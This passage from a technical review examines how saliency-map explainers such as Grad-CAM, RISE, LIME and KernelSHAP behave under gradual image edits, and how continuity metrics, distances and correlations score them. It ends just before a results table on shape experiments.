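For a 224-pixel image, the last feature maps of ResNet-18 have 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. A thin glasses frame and the eye behind it can easily share a cell. The Grad-CAM map can then get brighter as the frame appears, but it cannot show which of the two is responsible.

The enlarged map also blurs small movements. Bilinear interpolation never creates a value higher than the cells it blends, so the brightest point of the enlarged map is at the centre of a cell. If an object slides slowly to the right, brightness passes gradually from one cell to the next, but the brightest point stays in place, then jumps 32 pixels. A test would therefore record a jump if it tracked only the brightest point, but a gradual change if it compared whole maps.

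Selvaraju and colleagues examined two older networks, VGG and AlexNet, which have 14 × 14 grids. Earlier layers often have finer grids, but the researchers found that the earlier the layer they used, the worse Grad-CAM was at locating objects.

### Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM

Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order gradients to weight the cells unequally, so that the map covers several objects of the same class better. If g is the gradient at a cell, the weight of feature map k is

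$$\alpha_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{g_{ij}^2}{2 g_{ij}^2 + g_{ij}^3 \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k} \, \mathrm{ReLU}(g_{ij})$$

apart from a factor shared by all the feature maps. In ResNet-18, the fraction simplifies to 1/(2 + c), where c is the feature map's contribution to the logit. The weights therefore do depend on the image. If an edit raises a contribution from 1 to 3, that feature map's share of the heatmap triples in Grad-CAM, but in Grad-CAM++ it grows only 1.8 times.

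LayerCAM does not average the gradients. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell, if that gradient is positive, and adds up the results:

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(g_{ij}^k) \, A_{ij}^k \right)$$

In the glasses example, LayerCAM leaves out the skin feature, so the cell brightens from the first step. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM also differ when a pattern raises the class score if it appears on the left of the picture and lowers it equally if it appears on the right. The average gradient is then zero, so Grad-CAM leaves the pattern out, while LayerCAM shows it on the left.

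These differences can affect conclusions about a model. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) found that which of three chest X-ray networks had the most stable maps depended on whether the maps came from LayerCAM or Grad-CAM++.

### RISE

Masking methods usually test only a random sample of the possible masked images, so their maps depend partly on chance. Huang and colleagues ran their experiment with DIANNA, an open-source library. *How to find your artificial intelligence explainer* (Netherlands eScience Center, 2022) presents the library with examples of RISE, LIME and SHAP. Grad-CAM is not among DIANNA's listed methods, so the Grad-CAM maps presumably came from other code. DIANNA's default settings are a reasonable guide to how the other three methods ran, but users can change them.

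Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start with a 7 × 7 grid and switch each cell on with a probability of one half. They enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, crop it at a random position and multiply the image by the result, which darkens the hidden parts to black. After running the model on N masked images, they compute the score of pixel λ:

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N \, \mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i) \, M_i(\lambda)$$

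Here f is the confidence, x ⊙ M_i is the image under mask i, and M_i(λ) is the visibility of pixel λ under that mask. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes this score as the average prediction when the pixel is included, if we ignore the masks' smooth edges.

Every score therefore includes the model's overall confidence in the masked images. If an edit raises that confidence by 0.2 under every mask, every score rises by about 0.2 and the pattern stays the same. An unscaled RISE map can thus follow the model's confidence closely without showing which part of the image is responsible.

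Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and still found some noisy maps. A 7 × 7 grid has 2⁴⁹ possible patterns, about 560 trillion, so even 8,000 masks are a tiny sample. They also reported a deletion score, which measures how fast the model's confidence falls as software removes the highlighted pixels. For ResNet-50, the average score was 0.1076, with a standard deviation of only 0.0005 across three runs. Because that score is averaged over many images, individual maps may vary more from run to run.

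DIANNA's *Source code for rise_image* defaults to only 1,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid. It draws new masks for every image and has no argument for a random seed.

### How random masks can look like a discontinuity

The effect of random sampling is easy to estimate for simple on/off masks. For a pixel with little influence on the output, the typical error in its RISE score is

$$\text{error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s^2 + (1 - p)\, m^2}{N p}}$$

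where m is the average confidence over the masked images, s is its standard deviation and p is the probability that the pixel is visible. Suppose m = 0.5, s = 0.3 and p = 0.5. With 1,000 masks, the typical error is about 0.021. It falls with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many masks.

The second term under the root arises because some pixels happen to be visible more often than others. In this example, it accounts for more than half of the squared error. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of times it was visible would remove most of this term.

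Two RISE runs on the same image with different masks produce maps that both contain errors. On average, the mean squared difference between their pixel scores is twice the squared error of a single map. This is the minimum average distance to expect between maps made before and after an edit, even if the edit has no effect.

| Number of masks | Typical error in a score | Average map distance between two runs on the same image |
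|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.00086 |
| 4,000 | 0.010 | 0.00022 |
| 8,000 | 0.007 | 0.00011 |

In an edit series, the real change in the map adds to this floor. Suppose each step changes the true scores by 0.005. The real map distance is then 0.000025 after one step and grows with the square of the number of steps. It exceeds the floor after about six steps with 1,000 masks, and after two or three with 8,000.

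A graph of this series would start at zero, because the reference map is identical to itself. It would jump to about 0.0009 at the first edit and then barely rise for several steps. New masks would cause the same jump even on an unedited image, so the jump doesn't show a discontinuity at the start of the edit.

A constant floor would have little effect on a correlation, which depends mostly on how the distances rise and fall. But the sampling error varies between maps, so the distances for the first few edits can come out in the wrong order.

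DIANNA's saliency maps can also jump because, by default, it chooses the share of cells to keep visible separately for each image. It tries nine values from 10% to 90%, using 100 random masks for each, and picks the value that makes the model's predictions vary most.

A detector might output 1 if both lenses are visible and 0 otherwise, with each lens in its own cell. If each cell is visible with probability p, each lens gets a RISE score of p, and the rest of the image gets p². The predictions vary most at p = 0.7, but with 100 masks, DIANNA would pick 0.6 or 0.8 by chance for roughly one image in ten. The lens scores would then change by 0.1, and the others by 0.13 or 0.15. These changes are several times the typical sampling error in the table.

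Using more masks for the final map would not help, because DIANNA sets the share of cells to keep beforehand. Users can set this share themselves, as in DIANNA's general demonstration, which uses 5,000 masks and keeps 10% of the cells.

### LIME

LIME's patches, called segments, are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit the weighted sum to the model's behaviour around a single image:

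$$\min_{w} \sum_{z} \pi(z) \left[ f(x_z) - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_j \right]^2 + \text{penalty on large weights}$$

Here z_j is 1 if segment j is visible and 0 if it is hidden, x_z is the masked image, and π(z) gives more weight to masked images that are closer to the original. The fitted weight w_j is the score for segment j.

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting these explanations. If every masked image counts equally, the typical error in a LIME weight is about 2r/√N, where r is the typical error of the fitted sum and N is the number of masked images. With r = 0.2 and the 5,000 samples that DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image* uses by default, the typical error in a weight is about 0.006.

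In DIANNA, the masked images have almost equal weight in LIME's fit, so the fit is hardly local. LIME's software measures each masked image's distance from the original on a scale from 0 to 1, and the default kernel width of 25 is so large that the weight π(z) only varies between about 0.999 and 1.

An edit can also move the segment borders, because LIME's default segmentation algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels by colour and position. Suppose a faint frame and the cheek behind it form one segment of 1,000 pixels with a score of 0.3. When the frame gets slightly darker, quickshift separates it from the cheek. The frame's 400 pixels keep their score of 0.3, but the cheek's 600 pixels drop to 0. In a 224 × 224 image, this alone produces a map distance of about 0.001, even if the model responds exactly as before. *DSEG-LIME* (2024) compares several segmentation algorithms on the same photograph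 and argues that the choice of algorithm strongly influences the quality of the explanation.

By default, DIANNA then keeps the ten segments with the largest weights, marks each one only as for or against the class, and sets the rest of the map to zero. Suppose the tenth and eleventh segments have weights of 0.101 and 0.100. Sampling error can easily swap their ranks, so that one disappears from the map and the other appears at full strength. If each covers 1,000 pixels, the map distance is about 0.04, nearly forty times the distance from the new border in the previous example. But if a segment's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and it stays in the top ten, the map does not change.

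Huang and colleagues wrote that LIME "suffers from its binary nature" in the contrast test. Setting DIANNA's return_masks option to false would return the actual weights.

The way LIME hides segments may be one reason its maps did not change when Huang and colleagues rotated the triangle. XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* explains that the software typically turns a hidden segment grey or fills it with the average colour of its own pixels. LIME's code uses the average unless the user chooses a colour. Huang and colleagues drew uniform shapes on uniform backgrounds, so filling a segment that lies entirely inside the triangle with its average colour does not change the image. The model's output then stays the same, and LIME has no change to measure.

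### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP chooses the weights π(z) so that each segment's score estimates its Shapley value, the average change in the output when the segment becomes visible, taken over all the orders in which the segments could appear. With n segments, of which |z| are visible, the weight is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{|z|} \, |z| \, (n - |z|)}$$

Sarpong and Commey note that certain weighted regressions compute exact Shapley values. This holds only if the regression includes every possible set of visible segments, and 100 segments give about 10³⁰ sets. The values add up to the output for the image minus the output when every segment is hidden, a form of completeness.

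DIANNA's *Source code for kernelshap_image* divides each image into about 100 segments with SLIC, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. By default, it uses 2,048 masked images plus two for each segment, or 2,248 for 100 segments. SHAP's software uses 200 of these to cover every mask that hides or shows exactly one segment, and draws the rest at random.

DIANNA computes new segments for each image, so the borders can move as they do in LIME. It also fills hidden segments with the average colour of the whole image, which changes during an edit. If a white triangle covers a fifth of a black picture, the fill colour has a brightness of 0.2, which falls to 0.1 when the triangle fades to half its brightness. The scores at different stages therefore measure changes from different baselines, as they do when integrated gradients uses a blurred copy of each image as its baseline.

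This effect is smaller for glasses. If the frame darkens 1,000 pixels of a 224 × 224 image by 0.3, the average brightness falls by only about 0.006.

The published code also appears to put the scores on the wrong segments. When it hides segments, it matches score j with segment j, but when it draws the heatmap, it gives segment j score j − 1. Since SLIC numbers segments roughly in rows, most scores would land on a neighbouring segment. This would be hard to notice in DIANNA's *Model Interpretation for Pretrained Model to Recognize Geometric Shapes using KernelSHAP*, a tutorial that divides a 64 × 64 image into about 200 segments, each only four or five pixels wide. With 100 segments on a 224-pixel face, the shift would be about 22 pixels, enough to move a score from an eye to the nose. The shift would affect map distance less if the numbering stayed the same throughout a series.

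The table summarises how DIANNA treats each new image by default.

| | RISE | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked images per map | 1,000 | 5,000 | About 2,250 |
| Regions | Random 8 × 8 grids | Quickshift segments | About 100 SLIC segments |
| Hidden regions become | Black | Their own average colour | The image's average colour |
| Can change for reasons unrelated to the model | Masks, share of cells kept | Masks, segment borders, which segments make the top ten | Masks, segment borders, fill colour |
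| Values in the map | Continuous | For, against or zero | One score per segment |

### Reusing masks and segments

Using the same masks for every image in a series removes much of the noise from the comparison. Suppose a small edit raises the confidence by 0.02 on average over the masked images, with a standard deviation of 0.02. With 1,000 masks, the typical error in the difference between two RISE scores is about 0.001 if the images share masks and about 0.029 if they don't, because the errors no longer cancel.

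RISE averages the model's outputs, so with fixed masks and a fixed share of visible cells, its maps are also continuous whenever the model is. SmoothGrad maps could still have many small jumps even when the noise patterns are reused, because SmoothGrad averages gradients.

Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* uses 8,000 masks and the same random seed by default, so images of the same size get the same masks. It also accepts masks that the user has already made.

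Some error remains because all the maps share the bias of the chosen masks. If one region looks too bright in the reference map, it will probably look too bright throughout the series. Researchers could check for this by repeating the series with several sets of masks.

For LIME and KernelSHAP, the segments need to stay fixed as well. Setting a random seed is not enough, because the same random numbers produce different masks if an edit adds a segment. LIME lets users supply their own segmentation, but DIANNA's KernelSHAP function always computes a new one, so its users would have to change the code.

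The choice of image used to define the segments also matters. Segment borders from the reference face would cut across the glasses, while borders from the final image would follow the frame from the start of the edit. No fixed set of segments fits every image of a rotating triangle, so a regular grid of small squares may be the best compromise.

Researchers can measure the remaining noise at any settings by running the explainer several times on the unedited image, with new random draws each time. If an edit changes the map no more than the map varies between these runs, the change could be due to chance.

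## How semantic continuity is measured

To turn a series of saliency maps into a score, researchers have to choose an edit, a way to measure the distance between two maps, and a way to check whether that distance grows as it should. Huang and colleagues tried several options for each. The same maps can get a perfect score under one combination and no score under another.

### From edit strength to confidence

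For a perfect classifier, Huang and colleagues require a stronger edit to produce a larger map distance. Let θ_i be the strength of the edit in image i, E_i the saliency map of that image, E_0 the map of the reference image and D the map distance. Then for every pair of images,

$$\theta_j > \theta_i \;\Rightarrow\; D(E_j, E_0) > D(E_i, E_0)$$

The inequality printed in their paper instead ends with D(E_i, E_j), the distance between the maps of the two edited images, apparently by mistake. That version can't hold for every pair, because both sides are equal when image i is the reference image. For other pairs it is too weak. Suppose a single number describes the map, and it is 0 for the reference image and 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 after four successive edits. At the third edit, the map moves back towards the reference, but the printed inequality still holds because the map is 0.2 from the reference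 and only 0.1 from the previous map. The version above matches the hypothesis the paper states in words, which compares each map with the reference map.

For the face classifier, which makes mistakes, they split the requirement into parts. The edit itself has to change the meaning steadily. To define this, they imagine an observer with perfect perception, whose probability for "with glasses" rises whenever the edit gets stronger. A classifier is semantically continuous if its own confidence in "with glasses" rises in the same way. The requirement for the explainer then leaves out edit strength and uses the classifier's confidence p:

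$$p_s > p_t \;\Rightarrow\; D(E_s, E_0) > D(E_t, E_0)$$

The two requirements are the same if the confidence always rises with edit strength, but they differ when the classifier makes a mistake. Suppose its confidence over the four edits is 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, perhaps because a reflection in the lenses lowers it at the third step. If the map distances are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the explainer passes the confidence definition because the distance rises and falls with the confidence, but it fails the edit-strength definition because the distance falls at the third step. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their first definition contradicts correctness when the classifier does not follow the edit.

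The confidence definition can't be satisfied when an edit pushes the confidence below that of the reference image, because the map distance would have to be negative. Using the absolute change in confidence would fix this. The definition also sets no limit on how much the map can change between two images with exactly the same confidence. Once the confidence levels off, tiny differences determine the required order of the map distances. The distance must grow when the confidence rises from 0.9996 to 0.9997, just as it must when the confidence rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

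Despite the name, both definitions require increasing distances rather than continuity. A map that barely changed for ten steps, changed completely at the eleventh and then barely changed again would satisfy both, as long as each distance was larger than the one before and the confidence rose throughout.

### Edits that keep the meaning and edits that change it

In the shape experiments, a triangle turns clockwise by one degree per image, a triangle or circle fades into the background, and a circle gradually becomes a triangle. Huang and colleagues count rotation and contrast changes as edits that keep the meaning, while the circle-to-triangle series changes it. This classification makes sense for rotation, because a triangle is still a triangle at any angle. It is less clear for contrast, because they fade the shape until nobody could recognise it.

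Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, sort edits more finely. They studied saliency maps for agents playing Atari games, where they could edit the game itself as well as its pixels. A distortion changes pixels but not the state of the game, such as the faint noise attackers add to fool a network. A semantics-preserving edit changes the state of the game but not the concept under study, such as mirroring a symmetrical scene. A "fat-hand" edit also changes concepts the researcher wanted to leave alone.

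By this standard, rotating a triangle is semantics-preserving. Adding glasses to a face deliberately changes the meaning, so the edit fits none of the three types if it changes nothing else. But if the generative model also makes the face look older, the edit becomes a fat-hand one, and we can't tell whether the glasses or the wrinkles changed the saliency map.

Huang and colleagues made their face series with two generative models, InterFaceGAN and SEGA, which have a numerical setting for how strongly to apply a feature. They started from 48 faces without glasses and increased the setting for glasses in 20 equal steps, which gave 1,008 images including the originals. They also treated the generative model as the perfect observer in their definition, so an image counts as more "with glasses" because the setting is higher. They inspected the series by hand and discarded those with unconvincing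 final images, except for several kept for analysis.

Singhal and Rai (2026), in *CPathOGen*, checked their image edits with three separate cell-analysis programs. Their generative model produces microscope images of stained breast tissue, with controls for the positions of cells, the size and shape of nuclei, and colour. They took 1,000 starting points, moved one control at a time to five settings, and measured the resulting images with each program. For size, elongation, colour and sharpness of the nuclei, the median rank correlation between requested and measured values was 1.0 with every program. For solidity, which is lower when a nucleus has a dented outline, it was 0.9 with two programs and 0.5 with the third.

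One of the three programs had also labelled the training images, so the results from the other two are better evidence. Singhal and Rai still warn that properties they did not control for may change. They measured predictions rather than saliency maps, but the same check would suit an experiment with faces. Researchers could run a separate glasses detector on every image and measure features that should stay constant, such as hair and apparent age.

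### Should the map change, or just turn?

The edit-strength definition requires the map distance to grow with every degree of rotation, but a triangle turned by 30 degrees means the same as before, so its explanation should be similar.

Equivariance is a better requirement for this edit. A map is equivariant under rotation if turning the image turns the map by the same angle:

$$E(Tx) = T\,E(x)$$

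Here T is the rotation and E(x) is the saliency map of image x. Researchers can test for equivariance by rotating the rotated image's map back by the same angle and comparing it with the reference map. For an equivariant explainer, the distance between the two maps stays near zero at every angle, apart from small errors caused by the square pixel grid.

If the map isn't turned back, a growing distance could mean that the highlight turned with the triangle, drifted into a corner or spread over the background. The distance also can't grow indefinitely, because an equilateral triangle looks the same again after 120 degrees, and a map that turns with it also returns to where it started. Huang and colleagues write that the original image returns after 60 degrees, but the triangle is upside down at that point. They calculate their correlations only for the first 30 degrees, which avoids the problem.

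Even equivariance is a fair requirement only if the model treats the object the same way wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues studied an agent trained to play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent's saliency maps strongly highlighted a gap in the wall, which seemed to support a popular claim that agents learn to aim the ball through such gaps. When the researchers moved the gap sideways or mirrored the scene, the highlight changed in pattern and strength. They concluded that the claim does not hold for all gaps. They treated the change in the map as evidence about the agent, but a flaw in the saliency method could produce the same change.

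Checking the model's output helps to separate these possibilities. Singhal and Rai rotated tissue images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which should not affect the diagnosis. The predicted cancer subtype changed in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. For models like these, a faithful saliency map may do more than rotate with the image.

As contrast fades, the highlight should stay in place and its strength should follow the model's response. If the classifier's confidence stays high until the shape is very faint, a faithful map of that confidence might hardly change for most of the series and then fade quickly. Such a map would score lower on a test that requires steady change from the first step.

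### Two ways to measure map distance

Huang and colleagues measure map distance in two ways. Mean squared deviation compares the maps pixel by pixel. It squares the difference at each pixel and averages over all N pixels:

$$D(a, b) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (a_i - b_i)^2$$

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, if each is pictured as a pile of sand and work is the amount of sand moved times the distance it travels. For saliency maps, that distance could be measured between pixel positions in the image or between scores, say from 0.2 to 0.5. In the second case, the pixels' positions don't affect the result.

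Suppose a 64 × 64 pixel map is zero everywhere except in a 5 × 5 pixel highlight, where the score is 1. The table gives the distance for four possible changes.

| Change to the highlight | Mean squared deviation | Wasserstein over positions | Wasserstein over scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 1 pixel sideways | 0.0024 | 1 | 0 |
| Moves 10 pixels sideways | 0.0122 | 10 | 0 |
| Moves 20 pixels sideways | 0.0122 | 20 | 0 |
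| Doubles in brightness | 0.0061 | 0 | 0.0061 |

Mean squared deviation stops growing once the highlight has moved five pixels and no longer overlaps its old position, so a move of 20 pixels counts the same as a move of 10. If the highlight were a single pixel, a move of 1 pixel would count the same as a move of 10.

The Wasserstein distance between two saliency maps grows steadily as the highlighted region moves, which is closer to how people would judge the change. But it requires both maps to have the same total, so the software first rescales each map to sum to 1, which removes any difference in overall brightness. Negative scores are also a problem, because the distance treats scores as amounts of mass, which can't be negative. The calculation is also slow, because two maps of 224 × 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of positions.

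The Wasserstein distance over scores has the opposite weakness. It is zero whenever two maps contain the same scores, even in different places, so randomly shuffling a map's pixels would not change the distance.

Users can easily calculate this version by accident. The *wasserstein_distance* function in the Python library SciPy takes two lists of values and gives each value the same weight by default. If a user flattens two maps into lists and passes them to the function, it compares only the scores, not their positions, so the result for the three-pixel maps (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) is 0. To compare positions in two dimensions, the user would need SciPy's *wasserstein_distance_nd*, with the pixel positions as values and the scores as weights.

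Huang and colleagues don't specify which version of the Wasserstein distance they used or link to their experiment code, but some of their results suggest they compared only the scores. In their circle-to-triangle series, Grad-CAM's reference map was empty. An empty map sums to zero, so software can't rescale it to sum to 1, and SciPy accepts only weights with a positive sum. Without some workaround, a Wasserstein distance over positions would therefore be undefined for the whole series, yet they report a Wasserstein result for Grad-CAM in that test.

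If they did compare only scores, their Wasserstein distances don't depend on where the highlight is. The distance would be zero for a highlight that moved from the cheek to the glasses without changing its shape or brightness. It would also be zero, apart from small errors due to the pixel grid, for a map that rotated exactly with the triangle.

### Three correlations

Under the definitions, a series of images either passes or fails, and a single pair in the wrong order makes it fail. Huang and colleagues therefore use correlations to measure how close a series comes to passing. They calculate three kinds, each of which equals 1 for a perfect positive relationship. They correlate map distance with edit strength for the shapes and with the change in confidence for the faces.

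For example, take edit strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and map distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

Kendall's correlation counts pairs. The four images form six pairs, and in five of them the stronger edit has the larger map distance. Only the second and third images are in the wrong order. The correlation is the number of correct pairs minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total:

$$\tau = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

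Spearman's correlation replaces the distances with their ranks, which are 1, 3, 2 and 4, and compares these with the ranks of the edit strengths. The differences between the ranks are 0, 1, −1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. With n images,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{12}{60} = 0.80$$

Pearson's correlation uses the actual numbers and measures how close the points come to a straight line. It multiplies each edit strength's deviation from the average by the deviation of the matching map distance, adds up the products and divides by a factor that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

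$$r = \frac{0.55}{\sqrt{5 \times 0.0875}} \approx 0.83$$

Kendall's correlation is closest to the definitions, because it equals 1 exactly when every pair is in the right order. But Kendall's and Spearman's correlations ignore the size of each change. If the last distance were 5 instead of 0.5, both would stay the same, and Pearson's would fall only to 0.78.

Pearson's correlation responds to the size of each change, but it is also lower when the relationship is curved, even if the curve is harmless. If a map changes by the same amount at each of twenty steps, its mean squared deviations from the reference grow in proportion to 1, 4, 9 and so on, and their Pearson correlation with edit strength is 0.97 instead of 1.

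All three measures stay the same if every distance is multiplied by a thousand, so an explainer whose maps barely change can score as well as one whose maps change a lot.

The table compares four imaginary series of twenty edits, counting the reference image as a point with a distance of zero.

| Map distance over the series | Kendall | Pearson | Largest change in distance in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
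| Grows evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Grows by 0.001 per step, but jumps by about 1 halfway | 1 | 0.87 | About 1 |
| Grows evenly to 1, then shrinks evenly back to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Always 0 | Undefined | Undefined | 0 |

The second series has a perfect Kendall correlation even though it jumps in the middle, which continuity is supposed to rule out. The third series resembles a full 120-degree turn of the triangle, for which a correct explainer would score zero. A fixed blob would produce the last series, where the correlation is undefined because the distances don't vary. An edge map, however, could get a perfect correlation.

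Distance from the reference also misses changes between edited images. If the highlight moves from the left eye to the right eye between two steps, both maps may be equally far from the reference. Measuring the distance between successive maps as well would detect this shift.

LIME's published correlations also suggest that the Wasserstein distance is computed over scores rather than positions. In both the contrast and the circle-to-triangle tests, all three correlations are identical to three decimal places under the two map distances. By default, DIANNA's LIME maps contain only a few fixed values. If those values are just 0 and 1, and each map's highlighted area contains the reference map's, the mean squared deviation exactly equals the Wasserstein distance over scores. A Wasserstein distance over positions would be unlikely to give such closely matching correlations. It would do so if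 the maps only alternated between two patterns, but with evenly spaced edits, Pearson's and Spearman's correlations would then be equal, and in the contrast test they were 0.709 and 0.717.

Huang and colleagues omit correlations with a p-value of 0.05 or more, meaning that a correlation at least as strong would occur at least 5% of the time if the quantities were unrelated. The usual calculation treats the images as independent, but each image in a series is a small change to the last. If a saliency map of thousands of pixels changed by a small random amount at every step, for reasons unrelated to the edit, its mean squared deviation from the reference would still grow almost linearly, because random changes in so many pixels rarely cancel out. The correlation would be close to 1, with a tiny p-value.

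### Worst-case measures

An older group of metrics measures the largest change in the saliency map across inputs close to a single image. The research centre DFKI calls them "Neighborhood Continuity" and lists nineteen papers on them from 2018 to 2024.

The local Lipschitz ratio is the continuity ratio of Montavon and colleagues, restricted to images x′ within a small distance r of the image x:

$$L(x) = \max_{0 < \lVert x - x' \rVert \le r} \frac{\lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

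Maximum sensitivity leaves out the denominator. In the version that Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, describe, it is the largest distance between the map of an image and the maps of its neighbours:

$$\mu(x) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} \lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert_2$$

The neighbourhood N(x) contains images that the model puts in the same class as x and whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most a fixed amount. In this version, the neighbours come from the training data.

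The two-pixel model max(x₁, x₂) has the gradient map (1, 0) when the first pixel is brighter and (0, 1) when the second is. The Lipschitz ratio for these maps grows without limit as the two pixel values get closer. Maximum sensitivity stays at 1.41, the Euclidean distance between the two maps, as long as the neighbourhood includes an image in which the other pixel is brighter.

These measures would detect the sudden jump that Kendall's correlation misses, but a single outlying neighbouring image can determine the result. For RISE with new random masks each time, the Lipschitz ratio has no upper limit, because nearly identical images get different maps. In practice, software tests only some of the neighbours, so it may miss the worst one.

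In a 2020 master's thesis at KTH in Stockholm, Hedström tested continuity on image classifiers with four kinds of perturbation: random noise, rotation, sideways shifts and samples from a generative model. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, the results depended on both the perturbation and the distance measure, so researchers could easily bias the test towards a desired result by choosing a suitable combination.

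The highlight table shows how this could happen. If one explainer moves its highlight as the edit grows and another keeps it in place but makes it brighter, a Wasserstein distance over positions detects only the first change, while one over scores detects only the second. For the shape experiments, Huang and colleagues used three edits, two distances and three correlations, so each explainer could have up to eighteen scores. They published all the significant ones, which reduces the concern about selective reporting.

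### Which images count as similar

Kiourti and colleagues argue that many of these tests use the wrong neighbours, because they treat images as similar if their pixel values are close. A model may respond very differently to two such images, and the explainer then scores poorly because of a weakness in the model. In one example, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to every pixel caused a network to misclassify about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, the share rose to 85%, although the copies still looked much like the original.

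Under one proposed definition, two images are similar only if their pixels are close and the logit of the predicted class differs by at most δ. The score is the average Euclidean distance between the original image's saliency map and the maps of similar images, so lower is better. The method finds similar images by training a small generative model for each original on about 1,500 copies of it. This takes about 46 seconds for a 32 × 32 pixel image and three minutes for a 224 × 224 pixel chest X-ray.

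To test the idea, they trained a good and a bad classifier on each of three datasets: handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. On the photographs, for instance, the classifiers were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. They argue that a measure of robustness should rank the explainers in the same order for both classifiers if it describes the explainers and not the model. Their score did, but the older sensitivity measure did not. On the small photographs, it ranked integrated gradients last for the good classifier but fourth for the bad one.

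By their measure, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method, and integrated gradients was among the less robust. They also measured fidelity by replacing random sets of pixels and checking whether the drop in the logit matched the pixels' total score. SmoothGrad had the lowest fidelity of the methods tested. They did not test Grad-CAM.

If the methods rank the same way for every classifier, the ranking may still not reflect semantic continuity, because differences in the typical size of each method's values could produce the same result. Euclidean distance depends on that size unless researchers rescale the maps first.

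The limit on the logit is also loose. In their examples, they set δ to 5, a deliberately high value chosen to cover a wide range of images. With two classes, a logit that falls from 5.5 to 0.5 lowers the confidence from 99.6% to 62%, and a faithful map could reasonably change a lot in that case. The training also pushes the images towards this limit, because the formula for the logit penalises the generative model when the logit falls by less than δ.

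The score of Kiourti and colleagues penalises a map that changes when the model's response is roughly the same, while the confidence definition of Huang and colleagues penalises one that fails to change further when the confidence rises. But a model can reach the same output for different reasons. Suppose a dark frame raises the logit for "with glasses" by 2, and a reflection that hides the eyes lowers it by 2. The confidence stays the same, but a faithful map should now show both effects. The confidence definition does not constrain the map here, and the score of Kiourti and colleagues would penalise the explainer for the correct change.

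## What the gradual-edit experiments found

### A digit slides across the image

Montavon and colleagues ran their sliding-digit experiment in 2017, seven years before Huang and colleagues defined semantic continuity. They used a convolutional network trained to classify images from MNIST, a standard dataset of small handwritten digits.

With sensitivity analysis and simple Taylor decomposition, the total relevance in each quarter of the image fluctuated strongly as the digit moved from left to right, rather than falling on the left and rising on the right. Summing over a quarter of the image evens out much of the fluctuation in single pixels, so the full maps probably fluctuated even more.

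Only deep Taylor relevance propagation, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), gave reasonably smooth curves. The two-pixel model max(x₁, x₂) helps to explain why. Relevance propagation divides the credit between the pixels and shifts it gradually, whereas the gradient assigns it all to the brighter pixel. In the small ReLU network that Montavon and colleagues use to compute this maximum, relevance propagation gives x₁ − x₂/2 to the first pixel and x₂/2 to the second when the first is brighter. The maps for the images (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01) are then (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51), so the continuity ratio is about 1.4, compared with 141 for the gradient.

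Montavon and colleagues published curves for one digit and no scores. In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, Tětková and Hansen (2023) ran a larger version of the experiment on ImageNet photographs and included integrated gradients. They shifted, rotated and rescaled the photographs in even steps, and changed brightness, hue and saturation. For each edit, they chose a range wide enough to lower the average probability of the correct class by at least 10% at one end.

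When an edit moved the object, they moved the original map in the same way before comparing it with the new one. They averaged the correlation between the two maps over the range of the edit, then divided this average by the corresponding average for the model's probability. A score of 1 means the maps were as stable as the predictions. The table gives their results for ResNet50 on 391 photographs. In the convolutional layers, the LRP variant shown uses the same rule as deep Taylor relevance propagation.

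| Edit | Vanilla gradient | Integrated gradients | LRP (EpsilonPlusFlat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.468 | 0.478 | 0.923 |
| Hue | 0.442 | 0.636 | 1.053 |
| Saturation | 0.354 | 0.546 | 1.038 |
| Translation | 0.246 | 0.327 | 0.792 |
| Rotation | 0.127 | 0.209 | 0.796 |
| Scaling | 0.122 | 0.229 | 0.834 |

The translation scores are consistent with the sliding-digit results. Integrated gradients did somewhat better than the vanilla gradient but far worse than LRP. Training the network with more heavily altered images made almost no difference in the brightness test, so the problem does not seem to come from unfamiliar inputs.

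### Three edits to simple shapes

Huang and colleagues first used a convolutional network with two hidden layers that told triangles from circles with 100% test accuracy. Each image was grey, with a single uniform shape in the centre. They then correlated the strength of each edit with the map distance. Each cell in the table gives the score for mean squared deviation, followed by the score for the Wasserstein distance. A dash means that the correlation was not statistically significant or, for LIME under rotation, that it could not be calculated because the maps did not change.

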